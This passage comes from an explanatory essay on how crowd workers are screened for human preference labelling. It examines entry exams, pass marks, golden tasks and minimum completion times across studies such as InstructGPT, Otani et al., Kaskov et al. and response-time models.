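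Ma and colleagues used Midjourney users' own choices as labels for the pictures that came from those users. Between nine and 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs, and the researchers trained only on those with a confidence level above 95 per cent. If confidence means the share of annotators who chose the winning picture, each vote had to be unanimous, because even 18 out of 19 is just under 95 per cent. If it means statistical confidence that a majority prefers that picture, 14 votes out of 19 could be enough.

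Training only on clear pairs keeps many accidental wins out of the data, but it combines badly with an entry test based on taste. In the invented crowd above, take a pair where everyone in the larger group prefers the left picture and everyone in the smaller group prefers the right. Nine people from the original crowd would all choose the left picture 13 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent after the checks. The pair could then pass the confidence filter as clear because the checks had screened out people who would have chosen the right picture.

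InstructGPT's labellers judged text rather than images, but their selection is better documented. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork, and an appendix to their paper lists four selection criteria. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked language model outputs, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. The researchers also scored sample answers written by the applicants, and asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech.

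The team also hired a separate group of labellers who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened labellers. Screening evidently didn't make labellers agree more, although the two groups may have judged different material. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the screened group.

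This is good evidence that the main result didn't depend on the screening. It is less informative about close calls, because the gap between the models was large. Labellers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. A bias of seven percentage points wouldn't change which model won, but it could decide between two nearly equal answers. Both groups also came through the same two companies, so comparing them can't reveal a bias in who signs up with those companies.

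*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If every disagreement had been an independent mistake, equally likely on every pair, agreement would have risen to 81 per cent. Some pairs must therefore have been harder than others, or some labellers consistently wanted something different from a summary.

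### When the requester wants one standard

A requester can have good reason to select workers who agree with it. A games studio that wants pictures in its house style needs workers who can recognise that style, not workers who share the average taste of the internet. It should turn away those who can't recognise it, which means deliberately screening for conformity.

Ustalov, a co-author of the keyword study, defends a version of this view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a write-up of his 2023 tutorial at a machine learning conference. He argues the main challenge in labelling is getting annotators to understand the task as the requester does. He concedes subjective preferences make golden tasks harder to prepare, and recommends using a weaker model's outputs for them, as Pavlichenko and Ustalov did with DALL-E Mini.

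Workers with ordinary taste can still misunderstand a task, and training can fix that. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early projects found a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what paid labellers gave them. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, regular feedback and an open channel for questions. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, which is about the same, given the margins of error, as the 73 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves.

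The image projects also wrote down parts of their standard. Xu and colleagues told annotators to put realism and harmlessness ahead of a close match to the prompt in most cases. If one picture matched the prompt better but was more toxic, annotators were to choose the less toxic one. Wu and colleagues asked workers to judge by visual appeal first, and by the prompt when two pictures looked about equally good. An annotator who ignores these rules has made a mistake that the requester can identify, even if she sincerely prefers the other picture.

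Written rules leave some questions open, such as whether muted colours look better than bright ones. A requester can still settle such a question by choosing workers who share her answer, but the reward model will then predict those workers' taste. If she publishes it as a model of human preference, users will reasonably assume that it predicts the preferences of a wider group.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of "human values". *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their data, summarises their description of the labellers: 53 per cent were based in South-East Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and about 90 per cent had a degree. The survey found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and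 its successors.

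## Entry tests and pass marks in later image studies

OpenAI's comparison of screened and unscreened labellers concerned text. For images, the most direct experiment is in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023). Four groups of Mechanical Turk workers, each with different entry requirements, rated the same pictures. Workers in the group with the loosest requirements worked fastest, agreed with one another least, and rated generated images about one point higher on a five-point scale than the other three groups did.

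### Four sets of requirements for the same pictures

The researchers used 100 real photographs with captions and 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from captions. Three workers rated each picture from one to five for fidelity (how much it looks like a real photograph) and alignment (how well it matches its caption). Workers rated pictures one at a time rather than choosing between pairs. They earned 4 US cents a picture and could rate at most 40.

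Workers in all four groups had to be over 18 and willing to see offensive content. "Experience" in the table below means more than 5,000 completed tasks with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. "Location" means living in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand. The "test" had three questions, one of which asked whether English was the worker's first language. "Masters" was Amazon's label for workers it rated highly, using criteria it didn't publish.

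| Requirements | Agreement on fidelity | Agreement on alignment | Median seconds per picture | Fidelity of generated pictures | Fidelity of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location, test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

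The agreement columns give Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

The experience-only group's average for generated pictures was 3.81, further from the midpoint of 3 than any other group's. Extra noise alone should have left the group's averages close to those of the other groups, or moved them towards the middle of the scale if many people clicked at random. Otani and colleagues suspected that inattention had pushed the ratings upwards, and a simple calculation supports them. If half of this group's ratings were automatic fives and the other half matched the Masters' ratings, each of its averages would lie halfway between the Masters' average and 5.

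| | Masters | Halfway to 5 | Experience only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures, fidelity | 2.65 | 3.83 | 3.81 |
| Generated pictures, alignment | 4.18 | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Real photographs, fidelity | 4.58 | 4.79 | 4.78 |
| Real photographs, alignment | 4.81 | 4.91 | 4.94 |

The prediction is within 0.05 of all four averages, which is a good fit for such a crude assumption. The fit doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a worker who studied every picture and saw no sign of AI would also give a five. A few real photographs with the wrong captions would help to distinguish careless workers from careful ones, because a worker who reads the caption would have no reason to give a five for alignment.

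The groups also differed in ways other than attention. The location requirement changed which countries the workers came from and probably how well they read English, although Otani and colleagues note that workers often use software to disguise their location. The groups may also have been small, since 15 people giving 40 ratings each could have supplied a group's 600 ratings. Even so, a gap of a full point is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences between the three stricter groups could be.

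All four groups rated real photographs above generated ones, but the choice of requirements changed the size of the gap, which ranged from 0.97 points in the experience-only group to 1.93 among the Masters.

### Why the filter matters more for ratings

Otani and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons so that researchers could compare results over time. A generator can win a comparison just because its opponent is weak, and opponents go out of date quickly. A rating such as 3.1 out of 5 seems to avoid this problem.

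Their own experiment shows that such scores are comparable only if the workers were screened in the same way. In the main study, which used Masters, Stable Diffusion scored 3.09 for fidelity on 1,000 captions and an older generator, GLIDE, scored 2.56. If GLIDE's developers had published a score from a crowd in which half of the ratings were automatic fives, it would have been about 3.8, and GLIDE would have appeared clearly better than Stable Diffusion.

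Pairwise comparison gives some protection against workers who would give every image a five. In a choice between two pictures, the nearest equivalent is to click the same side every time, which favours neither generator if the requester shuffles the sides.

### Better questions instead of fewer workers

Before comparing the groups, the researchers tested two versions of the questions on workers who met the experience and location requirements. The first version asked about overall quality and used standard labels for the five ratings. The second asked whether the picture looked real or AI-generated, and described each rating more precisely. With the second version, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 on alignment.

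Adding the location requirement had raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.39 and from 0.10 to 0.26, so rewriting the questions helped almost as much as restricting the workforce to five countries, and it excluded no workers. Many of the workers who had seemed unreliable under the vaguer wording may have understood "quality" differently. However, the new fidelity question was also narrower. Asking which picture looks real doesn't measure which one people find beautiful.

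The three-question test raised agreement on alignment from 0.26 to 0.40 but left agreement on fidelity almost unchanged. This makes sense if the test mainly selected fluent readers of English, since judging alignment depends on understanding the caption. It also turned away fluent English speakers who had a different first language. Otani and colleagues found that collecting ratings from the smaller pool took too long, so they chose the Masters requirement for the main study. Researchers can no longer use that requirement, because the Masters label existed only on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

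Agreement also depends on the pictures. Agreement among Masters on fidelity was 0.41 for pictures made from ordinary captions, but only 0.13 for pictures made from DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts with rare words, misspellings and long descriptions. That is almost as low as the 0.11 in the experience-only group. The difficulty lay in the material, so a requester who saw only the 0.13 might have wrongly blamed the workers and tightened the entry test.

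Some of the disagreement was probably genuine. The researchers collected 60 ratings per picture for 13 captions whose pictures had received mixed ratings in a pilot. In some cases the ratings formed several peaks, which suggests that groups of people saw the picture differently. The researchers concluded that an average may not be enough to describe such results. Yet they also suggest improving quality by removing annotators who agree too little with the rest, which could remove the smaller group's ratings when a picture has two peaks.

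### From 7,765 applicants to 1,138

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer entry process. Researchers from the AI division of the Russian bank Sber studied what image generators do with words with several meanings. A generator asked for a "crane" may draw the bird, the machine or a mixture. Workers on two Russian platforms, TagMe and Yandex Tasks, looked at one picture at a time and ticked every meaning they could see in it.

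Applicants did five training tasks, and those who got at least three right could take an exam of 21 questions.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Began training | 7,765 | |
| Passed training and began the exam | 6,477 | 83% |
| Finished all 21 questions | 5,297 | 82% |
| Got at least 18 right | 1,138 | 21% |

Only 15 per cent of the people who began training passed the exam. The largest group of those who did not pass, 4,159 people, answered every question but scored below the pass mark.

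Inattention is one possible explanation, but these people had got at least three training tasks right and stayed to the end of the exam, so few of them can have been clicking blindly from the start. Language may have played a part, since the prompts were English words and the platforms were Russian. Some questions may also have been unclear. The researchers chose exam questions they considered unambiguous, but their own examples show how difficult the task could be. In one picture for "bark", an animal resembling a cat emerges from the bark of a tree. They say a worker could justifiably count this as two meanings, because a cat may bring to mind a barking dog.

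The pass mark alone could also explain the result. If every finisher had a 76 per cent chance of giving the expected answer to each question, about 22 per cent would have scored at least 18 out of 21, almost exactly the share that did. In that case, luck would have separated those who passed from those who failed, and there would have been no careless group.

The exam scores would help to distinguish these explanations. If all candidates were about 76 per cent accurate, their scores would form a single peak around 16 out of 21. A mixture of careful and careless workers would produce two peaks, one near the top and another around the score expected from guessing. If some questions were unclear, even the best candidates would choose the same "wrong" answer to them. The researchers could have tested whether language was the problem by giving randomly chosen applicants an exam with the word and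 its meanings translated into their own language, and checking whether they scored higher.

A trial could also show whether the exam improved the labels. The requester would admit a random sample of people who had narrowly failed, mix their work with everyone else's, and compare the two groups on new questions with clear answers. If people with 16 or 17 right did as well as people with 18, the pass mark was excluding useful workers without improving the labels.

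It is also unclear why 1,180 people left partway through the exam. Some may have found it dull or poorly paid, and others may have had a child to look after. Whatever their reasons, their departure limited the workforce to people who were willing and able to finish 21 questions before starting the main job.

### What the exam did and didn't settle

The researchers kept checking workers after they passed the exam. About one task in ten was a golden task, and workers who got one wrong could be blocked. The researchers also blocked people who answered in under a second. In all, workers completed 57,822 golden tasks, and 455 people lost access after failing them.

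If a single mistake led to a permanent block, there were at most 455 wrong answers on the golden tasks, an error rate below 1 per cent. A worker who barely passed the exam, with 18 of 21 answers right, would make mistakes far more often on questions of the same difficulty. The golden tasks must therefore have been easier than the exam, or most workers who passed must have been much more accurate than the pass mark required. This error rate would be too low if blocked workers could return and make more mistakes.

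Kaskov and colleagues report that 1,436 people labelled images, 298 more than passed the exam. They don't explain the difference, but the exam figures may cover only one of the two platforms.

Even these highly selected workers often disagreed. The platform first collected three answers for each picture, then up to nine if they didn't match closely enough. Answers matched only if the workers had ticked exactly the same meanings. Of 104,450 pictures, 9,496 never reached the required level of agreement. The researchers concluded that they couldn't treat the human labels as the truth, and listed differences in perception among the study's limitations.

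They also paid workers who had been blocked for a wrong answer to a golden task, because the labelling depended so heavily on personal associations. This was fair, but it also amounts to admitting that some of the blocked workers may have answered honestly.

The choice of exam answers could affect the study's main result. The workers who passed judged that about 5 per cent of the pictures showed more than one meaning. If the expected answers favoured people who counted only obvious objects, that figure would be lower than if they favoured people who also counted associations such as the cat in the bark. Collecting more answers from the same workers wouldn't correct this.

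### Comparing pass marks

Other studies have used shorter tests. *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compares programs that create new frames between existing ones in a video. *YaART* (Kastryulin, Konev and colleagues, 2024) describes an image generator from Yandex. For *TIQA* (Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), people rated the lettering in AI-generated pictures. For *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026), workers chose between two written answers to questions about long videos.

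| Study | Task | Entry requirement | Checks during the work | Basis of the expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Pairwise, images | Quiz, pass mark not reported | At least 70% right on hidden questions | A real video frame against a bad image |
| Kastryulin and colleagues | Pairwise, images | 16 of 20 | None reported | Not reported |
| Kaskov and colleagues | Ticking meanings in one image | 3 of 5, then 18 of 21 | Golden tasks, block after a wrong answer | Pictures the researchers considered unambiguous |
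| Koltsov and colleagues | Rating one image from 0 to 5 | 8 of 10 | One control question right in each batch | Scores based on a written scale |
| Islam and Song | Pairwise, text | Masters label, location and work record | 10% attention checks, all ratings discarded after a failure | Trivial questions with obvious answers |

The pass marks differ in strictness more than they appear to. Someone who gives the expected answer 80 per cent of the time would have a 68 per cent chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10 and a 63 per cent chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20, but only a 37 per cent chance of scoring at least 18 out of 21. The difficulty of the questions matters even more, and readers cannot infer it from the pass mark.

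Many workers failed an easy test in the frame study. Men and colleagues asked which of two images had the better quality, and their test questions paired the real frame from the video with a bad image. A preference for the bad image is hard to explain as a matter of taste, yet 54 per cent of the 3,189 workers failed the quiz. Another 14 per cent later scored below 70 per cent on hidden questions, and the researchers disregarded their answers, which left 1,033 trusted workers.

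The 14 per cent makes sense only as a share of everyone who took part. About three in ten of those who passed the quiz later failed, which is further evidence that passing an entry test doesn't guarantee careful work. The result also makes inattention a more plausible explanation for some of the failures in the study of word meanings. But the two exams aren't equivalent, because deciding what a strange picture shows is harder than spotting a badly damaged one.

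As in the age study, the golden pairs in the frame study were much easier than many ordinary ones. The researchers concede that some images were hard to tell apart, and they highlighted the most damaged areas in the instructions to help. This probably made the workers' answers more consistent, but it also taught them which flaws the researchers thought mattered, and a viewer watching the video at normal speed might have noticed different ones.

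### Tests that teach a standard

YaART's assessors had the task closest to that of the workers in the keyword study. They saw two generated pictures and picked one. Kastryulin and colleagues told them to consider, in order of importance, visible defects, match to the prompt and beauty. Three assessors judged each pair, and if they saw no difference on any of these criteria, neither picture received a vote.

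An exam can fairly test whether assessors follow this order, just as it can test whether they follow the written rules for ImageReward and Human Preference Score v2. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the answers to the 20 exam questions, or whether any question depended on beauty alone.

The order of importance affected the result. On the researchers' own prompts, assessors preferred YaART to Midjourney 5 for beauty 58 per cent of the time, but overall only 51 per cent of the time. If the exam had admitted people who judged mainly by beauty, YaART might have won comfortably. Yandex's standard therefore seems to have made its own product look slightly worse in this comparison, so a taste-based standard needn't favour the company that sets it. The overall figure reflects the preferences of people who put defects first, rather than those of people in general.

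Koltsov and colleagues wanted workers to judge how well a generator had drawn its letters and to ignore what the words meant. A score of five meant every letter was clear, and a four meant almost all the text was perfect apart from small flaws. The ten exam questions covered the scale evenly, and candidates had to get at least eight right.

If an answer counted as right only when it matched the expected score exactly, the exam tested how people used the scale as well as what they could see. A strict rater who scored every picture one point below the expected score would get every answer wrong, even though she ranked the pictures in the same order as the researchers and would have been ideal for pairwise comparisons.

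About 4,500 people supplied more than 500,000 ratings of 10,000 pieces of text, or at least 50 for each. The researchers dropped the five highest and five lowest ratings for each item and averaged the remaining 40. This limits the effect of careless answers that get past the exam, but it also removes honest extreme ratings when fewer than one rater in ten gives them.

Unusually, the researchers also tested whether workers had followed the main instruction. They asked five image generators to draw a real word ("world"), the same letters in the wrong order ("wrodl") and a nonsense word ("wuzxh"), and kept only pictures in which a text-reading program recognised exactly the intended letters. Workers screened with the same exam gave all three words similar ratings, which suggests that they were ignoring the meaning. There was no unscreened group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the exam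 made the difference or the instructions would have been clear enough without it.

### When nobody fails

Islam and Song did not set their own entry exam, but they required workers to meet several Mechanical Turk requirements, including having the Masters label. About a tenth of the tasks were trivial questions used as attention checks. The researchers would discard every rating from a worker who failed one.

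Like the one-mistake rule in the keyword study, this rule is harsh on careful workers when a job has many checks, but it had no effect here because workers passed all 40. Their perfect score suggests they were reliable but doesn't prove it, because workers who failed 7 per cent of checks would still pass 40 in a row about one time in 18.

One advantage of this design over a taste-based test is that workers could disagree with the researchers about the actual task without being removed. The researchers had planted errors of different severity in the written answers, so each pair had an intended winner, but they didn't use those pairs to judge the workers. Workers agreed with the intended choice in 93 per cent of ratings, and in five of the 152 pairs most of them chose the other answer.

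Workers also had to explain each choice in at least 20 words, similar to how applicants for Human Preference Score v2 could defend unusual rankings. However, writing an explanation takes much longer than clicking, and workers can ask a chatbot to write it.

### What papers leave out

Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and found that 20 included human evaluation.

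| Detail | Papers reporting it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of samples judged | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Worker requirements | 2 |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 0 |

Only two papers reported worker requirements, so readers of the other 18 couldn't tell whether the raters resembled the experience-only group or the Masters. In the experiment, the choice between those groups changed the fidelity score of the same generated pictures by more than a point. Publishing the agreement figure would have alerted readers to a possible problem but not its cause, since hard prompts can lower agreement as much as careless raters do.

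Otani and colleagues published a reporting template that covers the platform, worker requirements, pay, instructions, number of raters, ratings per item and agreement. It has no entry for how many people tried to qualify and failed, or for what happened to the answers of workers removed later.

In *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) fill part of this gap with a broader checklist, which they developed after examining 171 papers and interviewing ten experts. It covers worker eligibility, grounds for rejection and training. For golden tasks, researchers should report how they selected them, how often the tasks appeared and what score led to a worker's removal. The checklist is meant for experiments, not routine labelling, but the same details matter when the labels will train a reward model.

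Ramírez and colleagues also include dropouts, which they treat as a possible source of bias. If one version of a task is more tedious than another, different kinds of people may abandon each, leaving groups that are no longer comparable. An entry exam creates a similar problem even when there is only one version of the task.

By these standards, the newer studies are better documented than most of those in the survey, but still incomplete. Kastryulin et al. and Koltsov et al. report their pass marks without failure rates, while Men et al. give the failure rate for their quiz but don't state the pass mark. Kaskov et al. give the fullest account of an entry process, but they don't report the distribution of exam scores or which questions people missed.

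The most useful addition to a preference dataset would be the entry exam, including the pictures, the expected answers and the share of applicants who chose each answer. Readers could then see whether applicants had failed for preferring a grey smear to a sharp photograph or for preferring muted colours to bright ones. Requesters have a reason to keep the questions private while the exam is in use, since applicants could memorise them, but they could publish them once the job is finished.

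## Minimum completion times and what fast answers mean

A minimum-time limit that is too high removes attentive workers along with careless ones, because people who like one picture much better than the other tend to choose quickly. It removes attentive workers most often on the pairs they feel surest about. The rule can still look like the fairest check for a matter of taste, because it applies whichever picture a worker chose.

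### From one second to three minutes

Researchers have set very different limits. Kaskov and colleagues, whose workers ticked the meanings they saw in a picture, blocked workers for 14 days if they labelled an image in under a second. Pavlichenko and Ustalov set the minimum at four seconds for their age study and 15 for their keyword study. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) set a much longer limit for a text task in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They asked workers on CrowdFlower which of two written rules was more plausible. One example rule was that a mushroom with a white veil and a silky stalk is poisonous. Workers who finished a page in under 180 seconds lost access to the job.

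| Study | Minimum time | What the worker had to do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaskov and colleagues | 1 second | Label one image |
| Age study | 4 seconds | Probably a page of four pairs of faces |
| Keyword study | 15 seconds | A page with at least one comparison, showing eight images |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 180 seconds | A page of written rules |

Kaskov and colleagues' workers took 3.8 seconds per image on average, about four times the study's minimum. In the age study, workers took 23 seconds per page on average, about six times the four-second minimum. Both limits are low enough to accept people who work much faster than most.

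The three-minute minimum is less extreme than it seems, because reading takes longer than looking at images and workers could search Wikipedia for terms they didn't know. But it did limit their earnings. Fürnkranz and colleagues paid 7 US cents per judgement, so if a page held five judgements, nobody could earn more than $7 an hour.

### Timing the page or timing the task

Suppose a page holds four pairs and the requester wants workers to spend at least one second on each. She could set a minimum of four seconds per page or one second per pair. The times below are invented.

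| Worker | Seconds on each pair | Page total | Page limit | Pair limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks blindly throughout | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.2 | Caught | Caught |
| Looks at the last pair, guesses the rest | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3 | 4.5 | Passes | Caught |
| Guesses everything, then waits 3 seconds to submit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | Passes | Caught |
| Looks at every pair, finds one obvious | 0.9, 3, 5, 4 | 12.9 | Passes | Caught |

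The page limit misses two of the three careless workers, because one slow answer or a pause at the end makes up for several blind clicks. The pair limit catches all three, but it also catches the careful worker in the last row.

How often that happens depends on how many fast answers the rule allows. Suppose 1 per cent of a careful worker's answers take less than a second, and one fast answer doesn't make the next more likely. If one fast answer leads to a ban, she has a 63 per cent chance of being banned within 100 pairs. If the rule requires three fast answers out of ten, she would break it in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten answers. Toloka's image-comparison preset also acted only after several fast pages.

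### Why honest answers can be fast

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, as a worker glances back and forth between two pictures, each glance gives her a slightly unreliable impression in favour of one of them, and these impressions add up. When the running total reaches the boundary for one picture, she clicks on it.

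The drift, v, is the strength of her preference, or how far her impressions lean towards one picture on average. The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence she needs before she clicks. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give these formulas for a version of the model with a fixed amount of random noise:

```
chance of choosing the picture she prefers = 1 / (1 + e^(-2av))
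average time to decide                     = (a / v) × tanh(av)
```

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the one reward models use, with 2av as the difference in scores, so the drift-diffusion model agrees with the Bradley-Terry model about choices and adds a prediction about time. With the boundary at 1, the formulas give:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the preferred picture | Average time |
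|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (close pair) | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 (clear pair) | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When a worker clearly prefers one of two images, she chooses in roughly half the time she needs for a close pair and is much more likely to click on the one she really prefers. Her fastest answers therefore tend to be her most reliable.

Careless people, by contrast, are fast because they have a low boundary. If a worker needs only half as much evidence (a = 0.5), her average time on the clear pair drops from 0.48 to 0.19, and her chance of choosing the picture she prefers drops from 98 to 88 per cent. A requester can't tell from a single fast click whether it came from a strong preference or a low boundary.

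The model can also show which workers a minimum completion time would remove. The next table treats one unit of time as ten seconds. The careless worker in the table has a low decision boundary and gets no information from the pictures, so random noise soon leads him to click on one of them.

| | Average time | Answers under 2 seconds | Under 3 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful worker, clear pair | 4.8 seconds | 14% | 33% | 64% |
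| Careful worker, close pair | 9.2 seconds | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| Careless worker | 2.5 seconds | 53% | 71% | 89% |

Whatever the minimum time, a careful worker answers too quickly about twice as often on clear pairs as on close ones. Raising the minimum from two seconds to five catches more careless answers, but also nearly two-thirds of the careful answers on clear pairs. These figures exclude the time people need to take in the pictures before comparing them, which Sawarni and colleagues treat as a separate delay. With that delay included, fewer careful answers would fall below two seconds.

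Deleting fast answers doesn't always change the result. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that in this model, for a given strength of preference and boundary, the time someone takes is unrelated to which option they choose. If everyone felt the same way about a pair, deleting the fast answers would waste money but wouldn't change the split between the two pictures.

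When some people's preferences are stronger than others', deleting fast answers changes the split of votes. Suppose half the crowd strongly prefers a glossy picture (v = 2) and the other half slightly prefers a muted one (v = 0.5). The glossy picture gets 63 per cent of all votes, but its share drops to 58 per cent if the requester deletes answers under three seconds and to 52 per cent if she deletes those under five. A minimum-time rule can therefore favour one side of a disagreement, in this case the people who care less, even though the requester chose the rule without looking at anyone's answers.

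### Fast answers as evidence of strong preferences

Some researchers would rather measure response times than punish short ones, because votes are a poor guide to how strong a strong preference is. In the table of preference strengths, going from v = 2 to v = 3 raises the preferred picture's share by less than two percentage points, which would take hundreds of votes to detect. The average time falls by almost a third. With the boundary at 1, dividing the lead in votes by the average time gives the strength directly:

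```
clear pair: (0.982 − 0.018) / 0.482 = 2
```

The idea of using response time to measure preference is older than reward models. Sawarni and colleagues cite a 1979 marketing paper by Tyebjee that proposed it as a measure of brand preference. They also cite later work on economic decisions, by Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) and by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), for the finding that quick choices tend to reflect stronger preferences.

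Sawarni and colleagues applied the idea to images. They took pictures from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, treated an existing reward model's scores as people's true preferences, and used the drift-diffusion model to simulate both choices and response times. A reward model trained on both had a much smaller error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the method works when people behave as the model assumes, but not that real workers behave that way, because all the response times were simulated.

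Echenique and colleagues address a problem more closely related to minority tastes. In the example above, 63 per cent of votes went to the glossy picture because half the crowd liked it a lot. A crowd in which everyone liked it very slightly (v = 0.26) would split the same way. The average preference is about three times as strong in the first crowd. This difference can't be seen in the votes, but response times average 0.70 units in the first crowd and 0.98 in the second.

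Echenique and colleagues prove that averaging the answers with suitable weights based on response time recovers the average preference, even if each anonymous worker gives only one answer. With the boundary at 1, an answer that takes 0.2 units gets a weight of 4, and one that takes a full unit gets about 0.16. The method therefore gives the most weight to the fast answers that a minimum-time rule would delete.

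The method assumes that all workers have the same boundary, but a careless worker's is lower, so his clicks would receive some of the largest weights. If he clicked at random, his votes for each side would roughly cancel out, but they would add noise and pull the estimated average towards zero. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between rewards at different times, where it outperformed methods that used choices alone. They did not test it on image preferences, and note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

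*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a similar argument about reward models that must adapt to kinds of people missing from the training data. It proves that a few example choices from such people aren't always enough, and that adding their response times solves the problem, again assuming that the drift-diffusion model holds.

Real times are messier, partly because some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each worker's times only with that worker's other times. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

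Kaufmann and colleagues then tested response time as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared written answers, and found that it was not useful. They suggest that the interface was the reason, because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several other qualities and justify their choice, all of which lengthened the recorded time. Agreement between workers about a pair was a much better measure of strength. Clicking on one of two pictures is simpler and may produce less noisy times, but this has not yet been shown with real workers.

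### Eleven seconds per pair in the laboratory

The best evidence on how long people take to compare AI-generated images comes from *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment at Columbia University. Thirty participants each saw 60 pairs of images, along with the prompt. They pressed an arrow key to choose, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit and received $20.

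Participants took 11.0 seconds per pair on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 seconds. They looked at the two pictures for only about 4.4 of those seconds and spent part of the rest reading the prompt. A job with long prompts therefore needs a higher minimum time than a job without prompts, even if the pictures are equally hard to compare. For most of each trial, participants looked at both pictures about equally. In the last second, their gaze shifted towards the picture they were about to choose, which held about 80 per cent of their attention to the pictures by the time they pressed the key.

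These times give a rough idea of how many attentive people's answers the limits in use would catch. If the times followed a log-normal curve, the lopsided shape typical of response times, a limit of one second per comparison would have caught almost none of the answers, four seconds about 6 per cent, and 15 seconds about 80 per cent. The keyword study's 15-second limit was probably less harsh, since workers had eight pictures to look at instead of two.

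Crowd workers may also be quicker than laboratory volunteers without being careless. The volunteers knew a camera was following their eyes. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also left out pictures with severe flaws, so the differences within each pair were mostly subtle, and the drift-diffusion model predicts slow answers to such pairs.

Response time was a weak guide to confidence. Participants were highly confident in 45 per cent of the analysed trials, so always guessing "uncertain" would be right 55 per cent of the time. A prediction based on response time was right 58 per cent of the time, and one based on how often a participant's gaze moved between the two pictures was right 66 per cent of the time. The response-time prediction had to work for people whose data the researchers had not used to build it, so, unlike Kaufmann and colleagues' method, it could not allow for each person's usual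 pace.

Uncertain participants also switched between the pictures more often per second, so they weren't just looking more slowly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports a similar pattern for written answers. Annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, while those who re-read a response agreed more often. A long response time can reflect either indecision or care, and response time alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

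### Workers who wait

Workers do not always respond to a minimum completion time by looking more carefully. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed US workers on Mechanical Turk. They received 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5 per cent of workers said they spent the extra time on other things. One worker on Reddit described finishing a survey that threatened to reject "speeders", then making lunch and checking text messages before submitting it.

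In the same survey, 22.4 per cent of respondents said they had lost pay when a requester unfairly rejected their work because they had finished it too quickly. A rejection on Mechanical Turk also hurt workers' chances of getting later work, since it lowered the approval rate that many requesters used to decide whom to admit.

The survey is good evidence that a minimum time doesn't reliably make workers think, although workers have an interest in opposing time limits. It also covered the first people to respond, who may spend more time on the platform than most. The example in the question was a task with a minimum time of minutes, which is long enough to make lunch. Someone who must wait two seconds before submitting a page is more likely to stay at the screen. A script can wait even more easily than a person, since its operator only has to add a pause.

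Waiting also spoils the timings for any later analysis. If a worker knows at once that she prefers the left picture and then waits eight seconds to avoid a ban, her strong preference will look like a weak one.

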